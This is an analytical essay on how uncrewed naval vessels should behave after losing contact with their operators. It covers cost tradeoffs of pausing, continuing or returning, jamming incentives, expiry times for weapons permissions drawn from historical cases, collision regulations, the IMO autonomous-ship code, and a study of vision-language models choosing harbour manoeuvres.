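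The expected cost of a default is the sum of each cost multiplied by the probability of its cause. For Return, that is 0.70 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.95. Return has the lowest expected cost here mainly because equipment faults are so common.

It doesn't take much to change the order:

- **More jamming.** If jamming causes more than about 22 percent of losses, and the other causes shrink in proportion, Continue becomes cheapest.
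- **No enemy.** If only faults and outages can occur, as on a test range, Pause is cheapest when faults cause between a third and 60 percent of losses. Below a third, Continue is cheapest, and above 60 percent, Return.
- **A more dangerous trip home.** Return beats Continue by $1.55 million. An extra 4 percent chance of losing the $40 million vessel on the way back wipes that out.
- **A rare disaster.** Suppose continuing on old orders could cause an international incident that costs $5 billion. A chance of 1 in 5,000 adds $1 million to the cost of Continue, enough to bring it level with Pause. At 1 in 1,000, Continue is far behind both of the others.

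The last of these matters most for an armed ship, because nobody can estimate a chance of 1 in 5,000 with any confidence. It is better to remove the vessel's means of causing the disaster than to try to refine the estimate.

Estimates of the more ordinary probabilities are easier to improve. In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (2008), Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis asked ten experts how likely each of 63 recorded faults was to cause the loss of Autosub3, the successor to the submarine lost under the Fimbulisen. They combined the answers to estimate a 10 percent chance of losing Autosub3 on the minimum set of missions in a planned Antarctic campaign, or 17 percent if there were 30 kilometres of sea ice in front of the glacier. For a more ambitious set of missions, the estimates were 20 and 23 percent. Autosub3's owner accepted each of these risks in writing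 before the campaign.

A navy could do the same for each default before departure. The experts would disagree, but the admiral approving the default would at least have seen their estimates of the odds. Brito and colleagues also assumed that the submarine would travel the first 28 to 48 kilometres of each mission in waters where its team could still recover it. Many faults show up early, so a shakedown run near port is an inexpensive way to reduce the cases in the top row of the table.

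### When the enemy can choose the cause

An enemy can use the same table, and will jam more often if the vessel's default response to jamming benefits the enemy. The calculation so far leaves this out because it assumes that the default doesn't affect how often jamming happens.

Suppose 10 voyages in every 100 involve a prolonged communication loss, and jamming causes one of the ten. These ten communication losses cost $59.5 million in total if the vessels return and $75 million if they continue. If the enemy learns that the vessels turn back and therefore jams one more voyage in the hundred, that jamming adds $20 million and brings the total for returning to $79.5 million, which is more than the total for continuing.

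Jamming also has disadvantages for the enemy. A jammer gives away its position when it transmits, and the ship that carries it can't do other work. If these disadvantages are equivalent to losing $15 million per operation, and the enemy gains whatever the navy loses, then jamming is worthwhile against a vessel that pauses (a gain of $30 million) or returns ($20 million), but not against one that continues ($10 million). Continuing therefore deters jamming, although it is a poor response to a broken antenna.

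Keeping the default secret would help, but probably not for long. An enemy can learn it by jamming a vessel in peacetime and watching what it does, or sometimes by reading a press report, such as the one on Marine Link about the boats that stopped off California.

The navy could make its choice harder to spy on by drawing lots before each departure, so that a vessel that loses contact returns with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise continues. Even an enemy who knew these odds could expect to gain only 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = $14 million from jamming, which is less than the operation costs. Compared with always continuing, the lottery would save the navy about $10 million per 100 voyages in cases where something other than jamming cuts contact. The operators would know the result of the draw, so they would still know where to look for a missing vessel.

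Real enemies don't base their decisions on a neat table of outcomes, and one who is about to start a war may not care about the consequences of jamming. The lottery also doesn't improve a bad default. Pausing within reach of a hostile navy is dangerous enough that it should be left out of the lottery.

An enemy can also exploit a vessel that continues its mission after losing contact. An enemy who has seen the vessel's usual track can jam its communications and then avoid it, confident that the operators can't redirect it. For a patrol that depends on being in the right place, this may be as damaging as losing the vessel.

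### Stages and separate functions

A navy can choose a default that changes the longer a vessel is out of contact, and it can set a different rule for the weapons than for the engine.

*DesCert* (2022), a paper on certifying drone software, gives an example of a staged response. If a small drone receives no heartbeat signal for three seconds, it flies to a preset point, circles, and tries for five seconds to re-establish a steady connection. If that fails, it returns to its takeoff point. If it reconnects, it continues its mission, but it keeps a count of interruptions and returns at the third regardless.

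A counter that sends the drone home after three lost connections is a good way to deal with an unreliable radio. But an enemy could trigger it with three short bursts of jamming and stop transmitting between them. On a warship, reaching the count should probably start a more careful search for another link, without changing the mission.

Separate rules for separate functions also exist already, in humbler work. Melon Robotics advises that an underwater vehicle holding on to a structure when contact fails should let go and back away at once, and only then start its normal response. The dangerous activity stops immediately, and everything else can take its time. For a warship the dangerous activity is the use of weapons, and a specification could look like this (the times are again invented):

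| Time since the last valid message | Movement | Weapons | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Continue | Suspended | Try every backup link |
| 12 hours | Return if a self-test has found a fault; otherwise continue | Suspended | Listen, and report briefly at set times |
| 5 days | Go to a preset meeting point | Suspended | Listen, and report briefly at set times |

In the supply ship example, suppose the self-test in the second row catches 80 percent of real equipment faults and reports a nonexistent fault 5 percent of the time. A vessel that returns after a failed test and otherwise continues then has an expected cost of about $5.3 million, lower than that of any single default. Jamming rarely turns this vessel back, because an enemy can block the link but can't easily make a healthy radio fail a test that runs entirely inside the hull. The enemy's expected gain is therefore only $10.5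 million, still too little to pay for the operation. If the test is wrong, the vessel makes a needless trip home or continues with a fault, but it doesn't fire on anyone.

Suspending the weapons prevents most of the rare disasters that ruled out Continue. It also lets an enemy disarm the ship with a radio transmitter, which is a serious drawback for a vessel whose only job is to fight. For most other vessels the tradeoff is worthwhile, because the navy would lose at most one engagement, whereas firing on five-day-old information could start a war.

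The more general objection is that staged rules are harder to predict and test. If five functions each have their own timer and three settings, the vessel can be in 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and nobody will test them all at sea. Most of this difficulty comes from the separate timers, though. A single clock with four stages (normal operation and the three rows above) gives four combinations, or eight if each can occur with or without a failed self-test, which is few enough for a watch officer to learn.

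Outsiders need to predict even less, because a passing tanker is affected by where the vessel goes and hardly at all by which radio it is trying. Sakakeeny and colleagues want lost-link procedures to stay close to what air traffic controllers already expect. The equivalent at sea is to have only a few, predictable stages for movement, though the stages for weapons and radio can be more finely divided.

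Long stages are still difficult to test. The last row of the table takes effect only on the fifth day of silence, so a trial that ends on the third day never reaches it.

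## How long orders stay valid in silence

The specification above suspends a vessel's weapons after ten minutes without contact and ends its mission after five days. A navy setting actual time limits has to ask how quickly the vessel's orders go out of date. During the silence, a ceasefire may begin, headquarters may change the target list or the rules of engagement, or a government may close a stretch of water. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that at least one of these has happened.

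One remedy is an expiry time, the moment at which a permission given before departure lapses unless someone renews it.

The problem also arises with military units run by people. On 1 March 2026, early in the war with the United States and Israel, Al Jazeera pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on Gulf states, including Oman, which had been mediating for Iran. Arab Times' *Iran’s military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes Araghchi's reply that Oman "was not our choice" and that isolated units were following general instructions "given to them in advance". Araghchi had an obvious motive to blame the units, so his reply is weak evidence of what happened. But outsiders had no good way to check it, and any government whose forces act on old orders can offer the same excuse.

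### Peace by distance

Before radio, every warship on the high seas was out of contact with its government, and diplomats planned for it. The *Treaty of Ghent (1814)*, available in full from the National Archives, ended the War of 1812 between the United States and Britain. Both sides agreed to stop fighting on ratification, but captains would keep taking ships until the news reached them. Article 2 therefore set a deadline for each sea, and captors had to return anything they took after it.

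| Where the capture happened | Days after ratification |
|---|---|
| Off North America, from 23° to 50° north and out to 36° west | 12 |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, British and Irish Channels, Gulf of Mexico, West Indies | 30 |
| North Sea, Baltic, Mediterranean | 40 |
| South Atlantic, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 |
| Rest of the world | 120 |

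These deadlines settled who owned a captured ship, but they did nothing to stop a captain who hadn't heard of them. The American sloop Peacock left New York on 23 January 1815, before news of the treaty arrived, and on 30 June it met the Nautilus, a small warship of the British East India Company, in the Sunda Strait off Java. The strait lies south of the equator, so the 90 days had run out in May. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War)*, the British told the American captain, Lewis Warrington, that the two countries had signed a peace treaty. Warrington suspected a trick and ordered them to lower their flag. When they refused, Peacock fired a broadside that killed or wounded fifteen people.

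The suspicion was reasonable. Peacock itself had hoisted British colours that day (USS Constitution Museum, 2015), and an enemy could easily beat a captain who stopped fighting whenever someone said the war was over.

### The letter that didn't reach Shenandoah

Fifty years later, the same problem led to the loss of many American whaling ships. The Confederate raider Shenandoah, under Captain James Waddell, left Melbourne on 18 February 1865 to hunt American whalers in the North Pacific. General Lee surrendered on 9 April. In June a Confederate agent in England wrote to tell Waddell to stop, and the British government agreed to forward the letter through places as far apart as Nagasaki and Hawaii. The letter never reached him, according to Emerging Civil War's *Ending The War* (2020). Shenandoah took 24 whalers in the week from 22 June.

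Waddell had plenty of warning. Newspapers aboard the captured ships reported Lee's surrender, but the first lieutenant wrote in his journal, "I do not believe one single word." The Confederate president was in prison by late June, but according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War*, Waddell preferred the news of the president's 4 April proclamation, which promised to fight on by new methods.

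Waddell disarmed the ship only on 2 August, when a British merchant ship confirmed the defeat. In a letter that The Spectator quoted that November, he admitted that he would have given the news "little consideration" without an Englishman's word for it. *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*, a dispatch from the American minister in London, enclosed an article in which The Times asked why Waddell hadn't put into the nearest neutral harbour to check. An uncrewed vessel could have a rule to suspend the attack and go somewhere with a working link when in doubt about whether its orders still stand.

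The British government decided not to try Waddell for piracy. Lord Clarendon, the foreign secretary, explained in his correspondence with Adams (also printed as *Mr. Adams to Mr. Seward*) that a jury might well doubt that Waddell had believed the news, and that he had no guilty knowledge unless he believed it.

An uncrewed vessel would be even harder to stop than Waddell, because it accepts only signed orders. News from a newspaper, a prisoner or a passing British ship could not end its mission. Only an order from its own navy could, and that order might go undelivered, like the letter sent to Waddell at Nagasaki.

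An expiry time doesn't depend on a letter arriving. If Waddell's permission to burn ships had lapsed 90 days after he left Melbourne, it would have run out on 19 May. Shenandoah made its last captures before Lee's surrender in early April and its next one in late May, so this limit would have prevented every unlawful capture and no lawful one. But 90 days is a limit chosen in hindsight. If the war had lasted into the autumn, it would have stopped Shenandoah from attacking the whaling fleet, which was the purpose of the voyage.

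### Weapons that disarm themselves

Article 1 of Hague Convention VIII of 1907, as published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, bans drifting contact mines (mines that explode when a ship touches them) unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine has to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. A mechanism disarms the weapon, so nobody needs to receive news or make a decision.

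The rule for mines that stay anchored is looser. Under Article 3, warring countries must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", and to publish the danger zones if they stop watching the mines. The difference makes sense because a ship can steer around a charted minefield but not around a mine whose position nobody knows. An armed uncrewed vessel on the move is closer to a drifting mine by that test, and the explosive boat that ended up in Constanța harbour was closer still. If its builders had followed the one-hour rule, its charge would have become harmless an hour after its operators lost control.

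The convention is weak as law. It applies only when every country in a war has joined it, and the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure without contact. The article still finds that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines. For an uncrewed ship, the useful part is the engineering principle that a weapon should need continuing control to stay dangerous.

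### What a crew added on B-59

In October 1962 four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Their contact with headquarters was unreliable. Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, recalled in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* that the crews followed the missile crisis through snatches of American public radio. He was aboard the submarine B-59 when American warships cornered it on 27 October.

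The Americans were dropping small explosive charges as a signal to surface. They had sent the procedure to Moscow three days earlier, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington. Peace News, however, reports that the Soviet submarine B-59 received the message before it submerged on 25 October.

Witnesses also disagree about what happened next. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, by the officer who ran B-59's radio intercepts, describes the captain, Valentin Savitsky, as exhausted, under water and unable to reach the General Staff. According to Orlov, Savitsky ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there." He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

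Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky mistook American aircraft and searchlights for an attack and called for a dive and the torpedo. A signalling officer was blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. Arkhipov's own account mentions neither an order to ready the nuclear torpedo nor any intervention.

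Both stories may be true, since two other officers remembered an order on each occasion. The historian Sergey Radchenko is more sceptical. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he calls the evidence "contradictory oral history" and agrees with a colleague that the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small". But no one disputes that communications were bad, and Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that this may have helped push Soviet commanders more than once to consider using nuclear weapons.

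People usually tell this story to argue for having a human aboard, and it does support that argument. In both versions a calmer officer corrected the captain, and in Ketov's the officer did so because he saw a signal lamp and understood it. But humans also made the mistakes. Savitsky treated silence as evidence of war, and Waddell and Warrington treated true reports of peace as lies. An uncrewed vessel has neither a captain who might misread silence nor an officer who might correct him. It will do whatever its specification prescribes, so the specification should not treat silence combined with nearby explosions as permission to fire.

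### A rule for when to stop

The precedents support expiry times but don't show how long they should be. A simple calculation gives a first answer.

Suppose events overtake an order at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that the order still holds after *t* days of silence is then e^(−λt). An action under that order is worth *v* if the order still holds and costs *C* if it doesn't, so its expected value is

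v·e^(−λt) − C·(1 − e^(−λt)).

This starts at *v* and falls as the silence goes on. It reaches zero when e^(−λt) = C/(v + C), and solving for *t* gives the moment to stop:

**t = (1/λ) ln(1 + v/C)**

The B-59 episode gives a rough estimate of λ in a crisis. The submarines sailed on 1 October. In a chronology from the National Security Archive, their orders change on 15 October, while Arkhipov describes new orders on 23 October. These may be two changes, or one change that the sources date differently. One or two changes in the 26 days to 27 October give a λ between 0.04 and 0.08 per day.

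The table uses *v* = 1 and λ = 0.05, which means that an order lasts 20 days on average. The costs are invented.

| Permission | C | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the seabed | 0.1 | 48 days |
| Deliver supplies | 1 | 14 days |
| Use radar near a foreign coast | 5 | 3.6 days |
| Enter disputed waters | 50 | 9.5 hours |
| Fire on a listed target | 1,000 | 29 minutes |

One vessel could leave port with all five permissions and lose them one at a time. The survey permission would outlast the fuel of a vessel like Sea Hunter, so it hardly needs an expiry time. The permissions should not share a single deadline, because a 29-minute limit would stop the survey needlessly and a 14-day limit would let the vessel fire on information two weeks old.

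Only the ratio of *v* to *C* matters. In a war for national survival, hitting the right target might be worth 100 instead of 1, and with *C* still at 1,000, the permission to fire would last 1.9 days. This is the best argument for long permissions. A navy that expects heavy jamming and would lose the war if its vessels held their fire can rationally let them fight for a couple of days without contact. The same setting is much harder to justify in peacetime, when *v* is small.

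### Where the rule goes wrong

The event that cut the link may also have made the orders obsolete, which the formula ignores. If there is a 15 percent chance of this, the chance that an order still holds becomes 0.85 × e^(−λt). Permission to deliver supplies then lasts 10.6 days instead of 14, and permission to use radar lasts 9.5 hours instead of 3.6 days. The permissions to enter disputed waters and to fire lapse as soon as contact is lost, because the orders are already too doubtful to justify the risk.

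The original formula is the better guide for planned silences. If a submarine submerges on schedule, its silence isn't evidence of anything until it misses a planned contact. A specification could therefore give each permission two expiry times, a long one for planned silence and a short one that takes over when contact fails unexpectedly.

Silence should be able to shorten a vessel's permission to fire but never lengthen it or create a new one. Savitsky reasoned roughly that silence was evidence of war and therefore a reason to extend permission to fire, and he was wrong. An enemy who wanted an incident could also cause the silence on purpose. Under this rule, a vessel will sometimes hold its fire in a real war, which will be a serious disadvantage for some navies near some enemies.

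The other weak point is *C*. When *C* is large, the expiry time is almost exactly *v*/(λC), so an estimate of *C* that is ten times too low makes the permission last about ten times too long. If the true value of *C* for wrongly entering disputed waters is 500 instead of 50, the vessel should stop after 58 minutes instead of 9.5 hours. Few people could reliably estimate the harm from sinking a ship the day after a ceasefire to within a factor of ten, because it might lead to an apology and compensation or restart the war.

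Some of the cost may also fall on countries the navy didn't consider. According to Smithsonian magazine, Britain eventually paid the United States $15.5 million over Confederate raiders that came out of British ports.

It may be easier to start with a time limit and solve the formula for *C*. An admiral who can't put a number on *C* may still have a firm opinion about how old the information behind a shot can be. The ten-minute limit on weapons in the earlier specification, for example, implies that a wrongful attack does about 2,900 times as much harm as a justified one does good. Ten minutes is too short if the people who approve the specification think that ratio is far too high, and too long if they think it is too low.

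### Dates and boxes

A navy should write an order's expiry time as a date and an hour, such as 06:00 UTC on 14 March, rather than as a number of days since the last contact. A heartbeat signal confirms that the link works, but not that anyone at headquarters has looked at the order again. If heartbeats restarted the countdown, a vessel in perfect contact could carry a permission that everyone ashore had forgotten. Fixed dates make the vessel depend on its clock, so a vessel that has lost track of time should treat its dated permissions as expired.

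Some permissions also have to end in stages. A vessel 60 nautical miles inside disputed waters takes five hours to leave at 12 knots. If its permission to be in those waters ends at noon, its permission to stay that far inside has to end by 7 a.m.

Geographic limits work alongside the dates, and US weapons policy ties engagements to both a time frame and an area. The Treaty of Ghent set different deadlines for different seas because news travelled slowly. For an uncrewed vessel, location matters mostly because it changes *C*. A mistake in empty ocean does less harm than the same mistake in a strait full of tankers, so a permission might last 3.6 days in one area and 9.5 hours in the next.

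How much of a box the vessel can use depends on how accurately it navigates, though. If its position estimate could be off by 20 miles, it has to keep that estimate at least 20 miles inside the edge. In a box 100 miles on each side, that leaves 36 percent of the area.

### Broadcasts that need no reply

Expiry times would be a crude tool if vessels had to break radio silence to renew them, because a reply can reveal a vessel's position even when the enemy can't read it. In 1962, American listening posts couldn't decipher the short coded transmissions between the Soviet submarines and their command posts, but they could work out where the transmissions came from, according to the National Security Archive's 2012 collection.

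Headquarters can instead renew permissions by one-way broadcast, just as it can send heartbeats to a vessel under emission control. Each message carries a signature and extends a named permission to a fixed date, so an enemy gains nothing by replaying an old one. Navies already reach submerged submarines with very low frequency radio, which penetrates perhaps 20 metres of seawater but carries little data. Even at 50 bits a second, a 600-bit renewal, most of it signature, takes only 12 seconds to send.

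Headquarters could instead broadcast nothing until it wants the vessel to stop, and then send a recall. The letter to Shenandoah was a recall, and it shows that attacks continue if the message is lost. Renewals are therefore better for weapons, because the permission to attack lapses if a renewal is lost. A recall is enough for a seabed survey, where stopping unnecessarily is worse than mapping for an unnecessary day.

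Headquarters can make accidental lapses rare by sending renewals often. Suppose it broadcasts four times a day, each renewal lasts two days, and the vessel receives 70 percent of them. The permission lapses by accident only if the vessel misses eight in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of that in any two days is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. Under jamming they aren't independent, and an enemy who destroys the transmitter could end an entire fleet's permission to fire two days later. A navy that relies on renewals needs several transmitters, far apart, and probably longer permissions once a war has started.

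In return, its government can promise an hour by which every vessel's permission to attack will have ended, which nobody could do in 1814. Suppose that at noon on Monday it agrees to a ceasefire, and the latest renewal runs to noon on Wednesday. It stops sending renewals and broadcasts a recall for any vessel that is listening. By noon on Wednesday the permission has lapsed on every vessel, including those that have heard nothing for a week, so the government can write that hour into the ceasefire.

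## Navigating safely with nobody on watch

A vessel can still obstruct other ships after all its permissions have lapsed. It has to avoid them for as long as it is out of contact, whether it has paused, continued or turned for home.

### The collision rules

An uncrewed naval vessel has to follow the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. They cover all vessels on the high seas, including warships. A government may make special rules for its warships' lights, shapes and whistle signals, but not for how they steer, according to the text in *Navigation Rules* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean agency. Under Rule 2, nothing in the regulations excuses an owner who neglects a sensible precaution, so a navy that knows its communication links can fail could hardly blame a collision on jamming.

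Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". While the link works, an operator watching the video can arguably be the look-out. Once it fails, only sensors and software are left. The rule never mentions a person. It requires a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision, and IMO's new code for autonomous ships assumes that a navigation system can provide one. A strict reader would object that sight and hearing belong to people and that the drafters took a crew for granted, but the reading that allows software to keep the look-out will probably prevail. That reading still demands a lot of the software, which must, for example, recognise the sound of a foghorn when a microphone picks it up.

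Rule 7 suits software better. If another ship stays on the same compass bearing as it gets closer, there is a risk of collision, and a vessel in any doubt must assume that there is one. An uncrewed vessel at 12 knots and a container ship at 20, crossing at right angles, approach each other at √(12² + 20²), or about 23 knots. If the vessel detects the ship 6 nautical miles away, it has about 15 minutes to avoid a collision. A wooden fishing boat crossing at 6 knots may not show up on radar until it is a mile away, which leaves about four and a half minutes.

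Under Rule 8, a vessel should act in ample time and make a turn big enough for the other ship to notice, rather than a series of small ones. Software that recalculates the best course every few seconds naturally makes small turns, so it has to make one large turn instead and hold the new course until the other ship is past and clear.

Rules 13 to 17 settle who moves when two powered vessels can see each other:

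- **Rule 13:** a vessel that overtakes another keeps clear of it.
- **Rule 14:** two vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right).
- **Rule 15:** when two vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way and avoids passing ahead.
- **Rule 16:** the vessel that gives way acts early and substantially.
- **Rule 17:** the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, keeps its course and speed. It may act once the first is clearly failing to give way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision alone.

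Rule 17 is the hardest to program because it sets no distance or time at which the stand-on vessel should stop waiting for the other vessel to give way. An officer in doubt would call the other ship on short-range radio. An uncrewed vessel's short-range radio may still work when its link to the operators is down, but nobody is aboard to talk. The vessel can sound five short blasts, the standard signal of doubt, and should probably move earlier than a crewed ship would. In fog, neither vessel is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 19 requires both to go slowly and use radar and sound to avoid a collision.

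### Is a ship without a link "not under command"?

The COLREGs call a ship that can't keep out of the way of others "not under command". Under Rule 27, it warns other vessels by showing two red lights at night, one above the other, and two black balls by day, and most of them then have to keep clear of it. Designers may want an uncrewed vessel to switch on the red lights whenever it loses contact.

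Rule 3 defines a vessel "not under command" as one that "through some exceptional circumstance is unable to maneuver as required by these Rules" and therefore can't avoid others. A vessel that has lost only its link still has a working engine and rudder, so whether it qualifies depends on how it was avoiding other ships. It doesn't qualify if software aboard can do this. If it relied on a remote operator, it can no longer maneuver as the rules require, and the definition seems to fit.

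But losing the link may not be exceptional, since a navy chooses emission control and expects jamming near a hostile coast. If it sends out a vessel that can't avoid collisions whenever someone jams the link, it has arguably neglected a precaution under Rule 2, and showing the red lights doesn't excuse that. If a vessel needs an operator to avoid collisions, it is better to keep it out of places where the link is likely to fail.

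Showing the lights without cause is also dangerous. Other ships will assume the vessel cannot avoid them, and if it then turns to avoid them, it may turn into their path. Near an enemy, the lights also reveal that the vessel is easy to board. A vessel should therefore show the lights only when it has lost its steering, its propulsion or its ability to detect other ships.

The vessel also has to be able to show its lights and shapes. If the lights share a power supply with the engine, a power failure that stops the ship will also put them out, so they need their own battery. The black balls need a mechanism to hoist or unfold them. Rule 1 lets a government vary the number and position of shapes on a vessel of unusual construction, but only as far as the construction makes necessary.

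### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's MASS Code covers what the COLREGs leave out, including lost links. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026. The committee's resolution invited governments to put the code into effect on 1 July. The code isn't binding yet, but IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

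The code's official text covers cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so for the navy it is only a model. A prototype isn't obviously excluded if a company still owns it while competing for a navy contract. The resolution also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage.

If a ship loses communication after a security incident, under the IMO's code it should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until secure contact returns. The code sets no time limit, so the ship could have to stay in that state for a week. After an ordinary loss of communication, the ship needs to enter a fallback state only "when necessary". Its machinery has to support that state and tolerate the loss of the link.

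The code doesn't prescribe a particular fallback state, but any fallback state should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea, and should not create an "intolerable risk". Each ship's certificate comes with a record, close to a behaviour specification, that lists its fallback states, the conditions for entering them and what the ship then does.

DNV, a Norwegian classification society that sets and checks technical standards for ships, has its own guideline. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) says the guideline aims for safety comparable to or better than that of crewed vessels, whereas IMO asks for the level expected of a conventional ship. DNV calls the fallback state a "minimum risk condition". Taken literally, this is a stricter test than IMO's, because a ship that could reduce its risk by moving hasn't reached the minimum, even if its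 present risk is tolerable. The stricter test is better when contact is lost for days, because drifting near a coast may be tolerable for an hour but reckless for three days.

IMO's code also requires a human master who can intervene when necessary, operators who can always take over, and the master's approval for any change to the voyage plan. A ship with neither a crew nor a link can't fully meet these requirements. The master can at least approve every fallback route before departure, so that the ship can change course without further approval. But nobody can intervene until the link returns. A civilian owner can keep the ship where the links are good, which a navy preparing for jamming can't do.

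### One vessel in three places

The IMO allows a ship to have several fallback states, and the ship will need them. For example, a medium uncrewed vessel that cruises at 12 knots could lose contact in any of three places (the distances and drift speeds are invented).

An uncrewed vessel that loses contact in a traffic separation scheme, where ships going in opposite directions through busy water keep to separate lanes, should not stop in its lane. A ship a mile behind at 16 knots would reach it in less than four minutes. Rule 10 of the international collision regulations requires vessels to follow the general direction of traffic and, as far as practicable, to avoid anchoring in the scheme. If the lane has 20 miles left to run, a vessel making 12 knots should follow it for an hour and 40 minutes, then move well clear of the traffic before stopping.

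The second is a lee shore, a coast towards which the wind is blowing, in a gale. If the vessel is 10 miles off and drifts at 2 knots, it will run aground in five hours. Its anchor may drag. Returning is no safer if the home harbour is on that coast and waves are breaking across its entrance. The vessel should head out to sea at whatever speed it can manage. At 4 knots, it would be nearly 60 miles off after 12 hours. This is a fourth option besides pausing, continuing and returning, and a vessel whose specification allows only those three will be lost.

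Stopping is usually fine in open ocean. In heavy seas, however, a stopped ship tends to turn side-on to the waves and roll, so the vessel may have to run its engine slowly to keep its bow into them. A stopped vessel may also drift out of open ocean. At 1 knot, it would reach a shipping lane 60 nautical miles downwind halfway through the third day.

A workable rule is to stop and drift only if the nearest danger downwind or down-current is farther away than the vessel could drift during the longest loss of contact the navy expects. At 1 knot, a vessel drifts 120 nautical miles in five days. Most coastal seas have less clear water than that, so there the vessel will have to keep checking its position and moving back.

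All of this assumes that the vessel knows where it is, which it may not if its satellite navigation is jammed as well. Radar can still show a coast, and an echo sounder can measure the depth. If the vessel still can't work out its position, a reasonable guess is to move slowly towards deeper water and away from any traffic it can detect. This will sometimes be wrong, because many shipping lanes follow deep water.

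### When something breaks

Much of a crew's work is making repairs that never appear in an accident report. The IMO wants qualified people to monitor faults, verify their causes and correct them, either aboard or remotely. An uncrewed vessel that has lost contact has nobody to do this. It can restart a computer, switch to a spare pump or shut a valve, but it can't replace a cracked fuel pipe.

Gezer and colleagues cite European figures that are often used to argue for removing crews. Of the marine accidents and incidents that investigators examined between 2015 and 2024, 54.2 percent involved at least one human action. They add that the accidents that still happen may be worse without a crew to contain the damage. The percentage also leaves out the accidents that crews prevented, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. People ashore still write the software and plan the route, so some of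 the human errors will move there.

If its engine fails, the vessel shows two red lights, sounds one long and two short blasts at least every two minutes in fog, and drops an anchor if the water is shallow enough. The IMO wants anchors to work autonomously when a vessel is in a fallback state. A second engine helps only if it doesn't share fuel, cooling water or a control computer with the first.

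Sensor failure can be harder to notice. The software may mistake the image from a salt-covered camera for an empty sea. The vessel can detect this by comparing its sensors. If the radar shows a large ship a mile away in good visibility and the camera shows nothing, one of them is wrong. Rule 7 requires the vessel to assume that the ship exists until the software determines which one.

Rule 6 requires a vessel to be able to stop within a distance that suits the conditions, so one whose remaining sensors detect small boats at only half the normal range should slow down. A vessel that has lost both radar and cameras can't keep a look-out at all. It should stop, unless it is drifting towards a danger, and show the red lights. Losing both sensors is a much clearer case of "not under command" than losing the link.

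### People in distress

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges each country to require the masters of its ships to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to the ship. The Second Geneva Convention also obliges the warring sides to take all possible measures to search for the shipwrecked after each engagement.

For autonomous cargo ships, the IMO asks for a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, safe accommodation for anyone who gets aboard, and a way for them to talk to the control centre. The duty to help still belongs to the master, who may be on another continent. If the link is down, the master may never learn that anyone is in trouble. A navy should still prepare its vessels for rescues, even if it could argue that a master who doesn't know about an emergency has broken no duty.

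An uncrewed vessel can help people in distress without an operator. It can relay a distress call, since it may still be able to use other radio services when its link to headquarters fails. It can also approach slowly, stop its propeller, switch on its lights, lower a net or release a raft, and stay nearby. Even if it can't lift anyone aboard, staying nearby helps rescuers because a ship is far easier to find than a person in the water.

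The specification must define what these tasks override. In peacetime they should override the mission and emission control, because a survey or a hidden position is rarely worth a life. The choice is harder in war, since a transmission may get the vessel sunk beside the people it is trying to help, and an enemy can fake a distress call to lure it in. A commander should decide this before departure, because otherwise the vessel will sail past people in distress.

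### Letting software choose the manoeuvre

A computer can easily recognise a radio distress call, but it has more difficulty recognising a person in the water or a flag that means there are divers below. Conventional collision-avoidance software works with positions and speeds, so it would steer around the flag's buoy and might run over the diver.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tried to fill this gap with vision-language models, AI systems that take in a picture and answer in words. When an alert comes in, the software takes one image from a forward-facing camera, identifies the water, and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths on the image. The model picks a path number, or zero to hold position. The boat follows the chosen path at 1 knot until a human takes over.

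Researchers tested whether models could choose an acceptable path in 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person overboard, a fire or a warning sign. An image generator added the fires and signs. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, taking the majority of three answers, chose an acceptable path in 68 percent of scenes and needed about 16 seconds per decision. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45 percent of scenes, and always taking the path farthest to starboard in 50 percent.

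The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. The best model setting succeeded in 27 of 40 scenes, compared with 20 for the starboard rule, and the confidence intervals overlap (52 to 80 percent against 35 to 65). Christensen and colleagues also chose that setting from about twenty tested on the same 40 scenes, which inflates its score. In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices left the boat an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire after a minute, while holding course brought it 4.3 metres closer. The full system worked in five live runs, though someone raised the alert by hand and a slower model took about 30 seconds to respond.

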